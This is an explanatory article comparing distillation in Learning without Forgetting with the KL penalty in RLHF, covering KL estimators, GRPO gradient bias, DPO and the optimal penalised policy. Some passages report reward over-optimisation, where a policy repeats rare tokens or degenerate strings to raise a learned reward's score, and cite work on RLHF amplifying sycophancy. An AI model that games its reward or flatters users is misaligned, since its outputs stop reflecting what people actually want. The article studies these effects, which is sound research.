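# Penalties that keep a model's outputs close to an earlier model: distillation and the KL penalty in RLHF

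## Two penalties with the same form

An output penalty is a term in a neural network's training objective that grows as the network's outputs move away from those of a frozen earlier model, called the reference model. Developers add one when they train an existing model further and want to keep part of its earlier behaviour. The penalty depends only on the network's outputs for given inputs, so the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can change without increasing it as long as those outputs stay the same.

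Two widely used methods penalise a model when its outputs move away from those of an earlier model. Learning without Forgetting (2016) trains an image classifier on new categories while keeping its predictions for the old ones close to their earlier values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chat assistants, makes a language model more likely to give responses that people prefer and penalises departures from an earlier version of the model. The methods come from different fields, and their inventors gave different reasons for the penalty, but the equation is the same.

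### Why further training causes forgetting

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on a new task changes those weights to lower the error on the new examples, without accounting for the old task. The changes therefore tend to move the weights away from the values that suited the old task, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). The resulting drop in performance on earlier tasks is called forgetting. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on old tasks might cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks lost most of what they had learned after only a little training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen called this effect catastrophic.

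A network that forgets an old task when trained on a new one can learn both if training alternates between them, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Mixing stored old data into later training (replay) is therefore an obvious remedy, but it takes storage and computing time, and the old data may no longer be available.

Any remedy for forgetting also has to let the model learn. Freezing a network's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning, and methods that reduce forgetting often impair the learning of new material. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a measure for each side. Forgetting on a task is the model's best past accuracy on it minus its current accuracy. The failure to learn a new task is the accuracy that joint training on all tasks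 would give on it, minus the accuracy the model actually reaches. Both measures are needed because a model that barely changed would also have a low forgetting score.

### Output probabilities, KL divergence and distillation

An image classifier outputs a probability for each of its labels. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy when viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

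The usual measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and the value is zero when the two distributions are identical. KL is not a true distance, although it is often called one, because each output is weighted by P(x), so swapping P and Q changes the result. Forward KL, KL(reference || new model), is large when the new model fails to give outputs that the reference would give, while reverse KL, KL(new model || reference), is large when the new model gives outputs that the reference would not.

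Suppose a reference model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One retrained model almost never uses the second word, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Its forward KL is 1.57 nats and its reverse KL is 0.62. Another retrained model still uses both common words but uses the rare one much more often, with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Its forward KL is 0.35 nats and its reverse KL is 0.89. The first model is therefore further from the reference than the second by forward KL, but closer by reverse KL.

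Distillation trains one model to match the output probabilities of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the term in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* for compressing a large model, or a group of models, into a small one. They proposed treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from its weight values. Much of that knowledge is in the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. A classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot.

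Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to match a large one's outputs on handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the small network's training images. Once they had corrected a single bias value, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. When they kept only the 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction. Matching outputs on some inputs can therefore carry over to others, but how well depends on which inputs the trainer picks.

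### The three steps of RLHF

The best-known description of RLHF is OpenAI's 2022 paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors wrote responses to prompts and the team trained GPT-3, a language model, to imitate them. The result is called the SFT model. In the second step, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that predicts the contractors' preferences. The third step was reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model being trained, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

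In the third step, a reward model scores the responses instead of a person. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and training can exploit its errors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the score. A policy is over-optimised when the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls.

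### Penalising outputs or penalising weights

The main alternative to an output penalty is a weight penalty, which grows as the weights move away from their earlier values. The two penalties can rank the same changes in opposite order. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b × x. If a is 10 and b is 0.1, the output equals x. Swapping the two values moves each weight by 9.9 but leaves every output unchanged, while raising b from 0.1 to 0.2 moves one weight by 0.1 and doubles every output. A penalty on the sum of squared weight changes is about 196 for the swap and 0.01 for the doubling. An output penalty is zero for the swap and positive for the doubling.

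Better weight penalties partly close this gap. A well-known example, elastic weight consolidation, multiplies each squared change by an estimate of how much that weight matters to the old task. In the toy network, it correctly penalizes changes to b heavily. But the estimate is valid only near the starting weights, so the swap still gets a far larger penalty than the doubling.

Real networks have the same property. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) points out that reordering the filters in one layer of an image network, with matching changes in the neighbouring layers, produces a distant set of weights but an identical function. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) examined how much this matters in ordinary training by comparing weight distance with output distance in a small image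 classifier. From one pass through the data to the next, larger weight changes went with smaller output changes for most of training. Measured from the starting point, the two distances rose together, though the relationship shifted as training went on. Weight distance is sometimes a fair stand-in for output distance, but it is hard to know in advance when.

One drawback of an output penalty is that someone must choose the inputs on which to compare the models. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the average output distance to within a few percent. That estimate holds for inputs like those sampled, but a network may still change freely on other kinds of input.

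### The common form

Both methods minimise a loss of this shape:

total loss = new-task loss + strength × average divergence between reference outputs and new outputs, over the penalty inputs

The penalty inputs are the inputs on which training compares the two models. For text, they include the prompt and the part of the response written so far. RLHF papers usually write the objective as a reward minus a penalty, which training maximises. Taking the negative of the reward as the new-task loss gives the form above.

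The equation leaves four choices open: which reference model, which penalty inputs, which divergence and what strength.

| | Learning without Forgetting | KL penalty in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| New-task loss | Classification loss on the new labels | Negative of the reward model's score |
| Reference model | The network before the new task | Usually the SFT model |
| Penalty inputs | Images from the new task | Training prompts, with responses sampled from the current policy |
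| Divergence | Forward KL on softened probabilities | Reverse KL |
| Strength | λ | β |

"Softened" means that the method first makes both sets of probabilities more even, which gives unlikely labels more influence. Strictly, Learning without Forgetting uses a cross-entropy, which differs from forward KL only by an amount that training cannot change.

The choice of reference determines which behaviour counts as the baseline. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an SFT model as encoding fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. The SFT model also retains any damage that supervised fine-tuning did to the pretrained model, and a penalty for moving away from the SFT model does nothing to undo that damage. Other possible references include the pretrained model and an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run.

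In continual learning, the penalty would ideally be computed on all the old training data, but that data is assumed to be unavailable. Wang and colleagues list the substitutes that researchers have tried: new-task data, a small saved sample of old data, unlabelled data from elsewhere, and data from a generative model. Each differs to some degree from the data the old model was trained on. In RLHF, the prompts are fixed in advance, but the current policy generates the responses (they are on-policy), so the texts on which training compares the two models change as the policy learns.

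The choice of divergence may matter less than the other choices, at least for image classifiers. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, tried several ways of measuring the difference between old and new outputs and got very similar results. Values of λ and β aren't directly comparable, because λ weights a penalty against a classification loss, while β weights one against a reward score with an arbitrary scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so even a fixed β doesn't reliably predict how far a policy will move. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL, such as 6 or 10 nats.

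### Where the two penalties came from

Li and Hoiem wanted to teach a trained classifier new tasks without losing accuracy on the old ones, even when its original training images were proprietary, lost or too bulky to reuse. One of their examples is a construction-safety system that already recognises hard hats and safety vests and now has to detect unsuitable footwear. Their method runs the new images through the old network, records the probabilities it gives for the old labels, and then trains the network to match both the new labels and the recorded probabilities. They described it as a combination of distillation and ordinary fine-tuning. If the old outputs stayed the same on all relevant images, accuracy on the old task could not fall. They conceded that images from the new task may represent the old task poorly, and relied on experiments to show that the method works anyway. Another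 group had independently developed a nearly identical method, A-LTM, but concluded from its own experiments that keeping the old data was necessary.

The RLHF penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on existing melodies, kept a fixed copy as the prior, and used reinforcement learning to make a second copy follow rules of music theory. Because such rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, the penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from data and to keep its samples varied. This purpose is close to Li and Hoiem's. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun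 and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations. There, the prior was used mainly to keep the model to realistic utterances of the kind the recordings covered.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, took the penalty from this work and applied it to GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The penalty served to keep the outputs varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and, in tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". A coding error showed that the penalty could keep text fluent but could not make up for a wrong reward. The error reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Overnight, the model learned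 to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because the labellers had been instructed to rate such text very low.

Later OpenAI papers gave fewer reasons for the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training. The InstructGPT paper gave only one reason, to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

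All three of these OpenAI accounts leave out retaining abilities unrelated to the reward. The InstructGPT team did see forgetting, in the form of lower scores on public language benchmarks, even with the KL penalty in place. They addressed it by adding a separate term to the objective that mixed the original pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage.

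## How each penalty is computed

In Learning without Forgetting, the frozen earlier network runs only once, before training starts, because all the images it needs already exist. In RLHF, the reference model must run throughout training, because each comparison uses a response that the current policy has just generated. RLHF also has to estimate its penalty from samples, and some common estimation methods train the model towards something other than the stated objective.

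### Learning without Forgetting, step by step

Li and Hoiem start from a network with shared layers, which turn an image into features, and an output layer, which turns the features into one score per label. A standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Run every new-task image through the old network and store the probabilities it gives to the old labels.
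2. Add one output node for each new label, with random starting weights, and connect it to the last shared layer.
3. Train only the new nodes until they converge, with all the older weights frozen (the warm-up).
4. Train all the weights together until they converge.

The last step minimises this loss:

loss = new-task loss + λ × distillation loss + weight decay

The new-task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct new label. Weight decay is a small penalty on large weights. It pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their old values, so it does nothing specific for the old task. Li and Hoiem set λ to 1 in most of their experiments.

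The warm-up is used because the new nodes start out random and make large errors, and correcting those errors would disturb the shared layers. It helped ordinary fine-tuning much more than it helped Learning without Forgetting. Learning without Forgetting takes only slightly more computation than fine-tuning, because each image passes through the shared layers once for both losses.

The distillation loss first softens both sets of probabilities with a temperature T. If p is the stored probability of an old label and q is the current one, then

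p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T), and q′ᵢ likewise

distillation loss = − Σᵢ p′ᵢ log q′ᵢ

At T = 1, the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 2, which Li and Hoiem chose by a search on held-out data, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the old network gives three labels the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their square roots are 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100, which rescale to 0.703, 0.222 and 0.074, so the rarest label rises from 1% to 7%. Now suppose one retrained network moves a tenth of the probability from the top label to the second, while another barely changes those two but cuts the rarest label from 1% to 0.1%.

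| Retrained network's probabilities | Forward KL at T = 1 | Forward KL at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| 0.909, 0.090, 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.034 |

Without softening, the change to the top label raises the penalty nearly three times as much as the change to the rare one. At T = 2, the change to the rare label raises it twice as much as the change to the top one. Li and Hoiem minimise the cross-entropy, which in this example is 0.775 higher than the KL at T = 2. It therefore equals 0.775 even when the two networks agree exactly, so its raw value does not measure drift.

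Continual-learning researchers still use distillation to retain old knowledge, but Hess, Jha and colleagues argue in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* (2026) that it can't provide the extra benefit of training on old and new data together.

### The KL penalty on one response

Once the policy π has answered a prompt x with a response y, and the reward model has given it a score r, the policy and the reference model ρ each compute the probability of every token in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. At each token, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues subtract the total from the score:

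R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β Σₜ log( π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / ρ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) )

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the per-token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio for the whole response. The average of this log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy is the reverse KL.

Suppose the policy answers a question about a film with "The film was wonderful", the reward model scores the answer at 1.00, and β is 0.02. This β is realistic, since OpenAI's team got its best results with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

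| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 | 0.0045 |
| film | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.118 | −0.0024 |
| wonderful | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.485 | 0.0497 |
| Total | | | 2.590 | 0.0518 |

The penalised reward is 0.948. Almost all of the penalty comes from "wonderful", which is twelve times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

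The penalty on a single response can also be negative, which raises the reward. If the policy had ended the same sentence with "fine", to which it gives a probability of 0.05 and the reference gives 0.30, the log-ratios would add up to −1.686 and the penalised reward would be 1.034. KL itself is never negative, so a single response can give a poor estimate of it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce the noise in this estimate in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* by replacing the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL over all possible next tokens at that point.

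The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), treats R as a plain number and limits the size of each step. It never differentiates the penalty, which affects training only by changing each response's R.

Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, long passages contribute most of it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, apply this to models that check their own answers. Writing a solution adds hundreds of terms to the sum, while deciding whether to stop or try again adds about one. They conclude that the penalty restricts changes in how a model writes solutions much more than changes in when it revises them. Their argument concerns the total penalty, though, and the formula weights both kinds of change equally per token.

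### How the pull grows with drift

When training starts, the two models are identical, so both penalties have zero gradient and don't affect the first update. In Learning without Forgetting, this also holds for the first step of full training after the warm-up, because the warm-up freezes every weight that the old outputs depend on. The penalties take effect only once the outputs have changed.

Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the exact gradients with respect to a model's scores before softmax. If p is the reference distribution and q the new one, then

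gradient of forward KL for output i = qᵢ − pᵢ

gradient of reverse KL for output i = qᵢ (sᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ sⱼ), where sᵢ = log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The table applies the formulas to answer A as the new model gives it a higher probability.

| New model's probability for A | Pull from forward KL | Pull from reverse KL |
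|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Close to the reference, the forward and reverse KL pull the model back about equally hard, and both pull harder as it drifts. Farther away, the forward KL keeps pulling harder, but the pull of the reverse KL peaks and then fades, because the reverse KL weights each answer by how often the new model gives it. A policy that has almost stopped answering B seldom produces a B for the penalty to act on. The reverse KL itself still rises as the model drifts, so a policy can have a high KL but be pulled back only weakly.

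In practice, rounding can make the penalty's gradient slightly nonzero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. Amos shows that this can happen at ordinary 32-bit precision, and that rounding can also turn a small real gradient into zero. In an earlier distillation experiment that Amos cites, a common optimiser amplified such small false gradients until a student model moved away from a teacher it had exactly matched. Amos measured only the rounding errors, not their effect on training, and notes that in reinforcement learning the reward's gradient may be much larger than the error.

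### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which steers the policy towards a chosen KL, changes β after each batch.

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the raw error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. A KL of 6.3 would raise β by 0.5%, and a KL below the target would lower it. Because no update can change β by more than 2%, doubling it takes about 35 updates in a row. If the policy drifts quickly, the KL can rise well above the target before β is large enough to bring it back down.

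*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an experiment that may show this. When PPO was run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05, the reward rose at first, then began to fall midway through training. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty had come to dominate the reward.

### Putting the KL estimate in the loss

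DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss, as β times an estimate of the KL at each token. The software differentiates this term directly.

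Three estimates are in common use, under names that the researcher John Schulman gave them in a blog post. Each takes a sampled token or response and the probabilities π and ρ that the two models give it:

- k1 = log(π/ρ), the log-ratio from the worked example
- k2 = ½ (log(π/ρ))²
- k3 = ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ)

The expected values of k1 and k3 over samples from the policy equal the reverse KL, while that of k2 is close to it only when the two models are similar. k3 is the natural choice for measuring KL because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than k1. GRPO also uses k3 as a loss.

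Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of the KL can still have the wrong gradient. The KL is an average over the policy's own responses. A change in the weights alters it by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. Software that differentiates a loss treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it captures only the change in the log-ratios. Placing the estimate in the reward captures only the change in frequencies.

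The two-answer question shows what each placement leaves out. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.8, the correct pull back towards the reference is 0.22.

| Estimate | Average pull when in the loss | Average pull when in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| k2 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| k3 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

For k1 and k3, the two placements add up to the correct 0.22. With k1, the reward placement supplies all of it, which is why the original PPO method works. In the loss, k1 gives no pull on average and only adds noise. k2 has the wrong average value, but its gradient is right when it is in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same expected gradient. k3 in the reward gives a pull with the wrong sign. Because k3 is large for any answer whose probability has moved far in either direction,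 it deducts more from B, which the policy already gives too rarely, than from A.

The pull of 0.30 for k3 in the loss equals that of the forward KL in the previous table, and Tang and Munos show that this match holds beyond this example. GRPO's penalty estimates the reverse KL, but its gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, the direction Learning without Forgetting uses. The match applies only to single tokens, because a true forward KL over whole responses would compare the models on text generated by the reference model rather than by the policy, as GRPO does.

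Liu and colleagues describe how k3, when used in the loss, weights individual samples unevenly. It pushes overused words down too weakly and can push underused words up much too strongly. In the film example, the policy was twelve times as likely as the reference to use "wonderful". The correct gradient pushes that word down with a weight of 2.48, its log-ratio, but k3 gives a weight of 0.92, and the weight can never exceed 1 however much the policy overuses a word. The policy was one sixth as likely as the reference to use "fine", so the correct gradient pushes that word up with a weight of 1.79, but k3 gives 5.

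### What the wrong gradient does to training

The error matters little while the policy stays near its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a light penalty, and k3 in the loss reached about the same reward for a given KL as the correct gradient. They then tested a large gap by training an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on the smaller model's own responses. The correct token-by-token gradient steadily reduced the KL, while the k3 loss made little progress.

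Even the correct token-by-token gradient is incomplete, because it omits how an early token changes which later tokens the policy samples and how far those are from the reference. Crediting each token with the log-ratios that follow it reduced the KL even faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison of placements in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with either k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, and with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, many runs were unstable, and the stable ones did about as well as runs with no penalty. Both results fit the table above. Training was stable with the other two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss.

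Of these two, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the unbiased gradient. However, they compared the methods at equal β, and the same β gives a different penalty strength in each. Larger values of β lowered accuracy in their runs, so part of the gap could come from k3 acting as a stronger penalty. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison at equal KL.

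All of this assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Training systems often reuse a batch for several updates or generate responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, and then the estimates have the wrong values too. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the result estimates neither KL direction on tokens from any other source. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each term by the current policy's probability for the sample divided by the older policy's. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO applies this correction automatically when the penalty is in the reward, whereas implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually omit it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes GRPO's gradient as a biased estimate for its intended objective.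 When Shah and colleagues trained on responses from older copies, no version had an exact gradient, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

Several papers propose fixes. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives corrected loss terms for both KL directions, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines k3's value with k2's gradient. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, nearly every GRPO implementation still differentiates k3. It recommends putting the KL in the reward until software libraries adopt a fix. Two papers that both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" may therefore describe different penalties. To compare them, a reader needs to know which KL estimate each used and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

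### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the human comparisons themselves. It has no reward model, samples no responses during training and adds no penalty term, yet it keeps both β and the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives it from the solution to the RLHF problem. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the reverse KL is

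π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

A policy's log-ratio against the reference, multiplied by β, can therefore stand in for the reward. The usual model of human preferences says that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l is

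DPO loss = − log σ( β [ log( π(w | x) / ρ(w | x) ) − log( π(l | x) / ρ(l | x) ) ] )

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the policy doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between the log-ratios is 1.386. With β = 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.626. With a larger β, the same gap gives a lower loss, so the policy can fit the comparisons without moving as far. For a pair on which 90% of labellers agree, the loss is lowest when the gap is 22 nats at β = 0.1, or 4.4 nats at β = 0.5.

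The DPO loss only partly resembles a penalty. It compares the models on stored responses alone, and because it depends on the gap between two log-ratios, it can fall even as both responses become less probable. If the data always favour the same response in a pair, widening the gap always lowers the loss. β then controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as the gap widens, and no term pulls the policy back towards the earlier model.

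## What the mathematics says is held fixed

Direct preference optimisation is based on a formula for the policy that RLHF would reach if training maximised its objective perfectly. This formula shows which parts of the reference model's behaviour the KL penalty protects on the training prompts. Forgetting usually shows up on other inputs, where the relevant results relate the loss on an old task to changes in the model's outputs on that task's inputs.

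### The policy that maximises penalised reward

With π for the policy, ρ for the reference model and r for the reward, as before, RLHF maximises this objective on a single prompt, where the sums run over all responses y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of which policy does best:

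1. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).
2. The products ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Substituting π* into the first step gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimal policy.

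Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.639 | 0.320 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that π* has the smallest KL of any policy with the same expected reward. No policy here can have an expected reward of 0.54 and a KL below 0.12, because it would have a higher J than π*, which maximizes J. Changing β therefore moves the optimum along the best available trade-off between reward and drift.

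### What the optimum keeps

B stays twice as likely as C in every row, even though their combined probability more than triples, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general rule for any two responses:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

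If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the odds stay at their reference value whatever β is. In mathematics training, correct answers usually earn 1 and wrong answers 0, so a perfectly trained policy would choose among correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference does. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect because a correct but unusual solution stays unusual, though it is an advantage for someone who wants to keep the reference's behavior.

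Scores from a learned reward model are rarely exactly equal, and a small β magnifies small differences. At β = 0.02, a score difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response relative to the other by about 12. β also determines whether a common response or a better but rarer one is more likely at the optimum. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.00, and the reference model produces the lower-scoring response about 6.7 times as often. At the optimum, the common response is more likely when β is above 0.13, and the better one is more likely when β is below it.

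Responses with zero probability under the reference also stay at zero, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers an intuition for both properties by treating the reference as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the strength of new evidence. Evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero, and evidence that supports two hypotheses equally does not change their relative odds.

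The rule about zeros has little direct effect on language models, because softmax gives every token at least a small probability. For rare responses, the relevant limit is how much the formula can multiply a probability, which is at most exp(1/β) if rewards lie between 0 and 1. That is 55 at β = 0.25 but about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02, so a weak penalty allows an extremely rare response to become the most common one. In practice this usually doesn't happen, because training cannot reinforce a response that the policy never samples.

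A penalised policy can leave a response with a probability too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula for the optimal policy that such a policy cannot collapse onto a few responses, because every response with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability. But GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if both were equally likely under the reference model.

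Average behaviour can also shift in ways that nobody intended to reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the change in the average of any measurable property g of the responses:

average of g under π* − average of g under ρ = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is over responses from the reference. It is positive if responses with more of the property tend to have higher values of exp(r/β), and zero if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose response A is 20 words long and responses B and C are each 50. The average length is then 29 words under the reference and 49 under the optimum at β = 0.25, even though the reward isn't based on length. If all three responses were equally likely to be formal in tone, the share of formal responses would not change.

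These results assume that training finds the exact optimum and can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. Under that assumption, the model keeps exactly its reference behaviour on any training prompt where every response earns the same reward. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning on one prompt can change its behaviour on another. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that methods such as PPO and GRPO optimise approximations of the objective. A trained model may therefore be some way from the optimum that the formula describes.

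### Why the direction of the KL matters

Suppose again that the reference gives two answers, A and B, equally often. The table shows the KL divergence in both directions as the new model's probability of answering B falls toward zero.

| New probability of B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

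As the policy's probability of B falls to zero, the reverse KL reaches only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the forward KL grows without limit. More generally, a policy that drops a share m of the reference's responses and keeps the rest in the same proportions has a reverse KL of −log(1 − m), so dropping 90% of them gives 2.3 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats as one of their targets. A policy could drop 99.75% of the responses at that KL, though theirs need not have done so.

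The direction also changes the optimum. With a forward KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is

π(y) = β ρ(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded responses again keep their odds. In the three-response example, the two penalties leave A, the unrewarded response, with these probabilities:

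| β | A under a reverse KL penalty | A under a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.452 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.068 |

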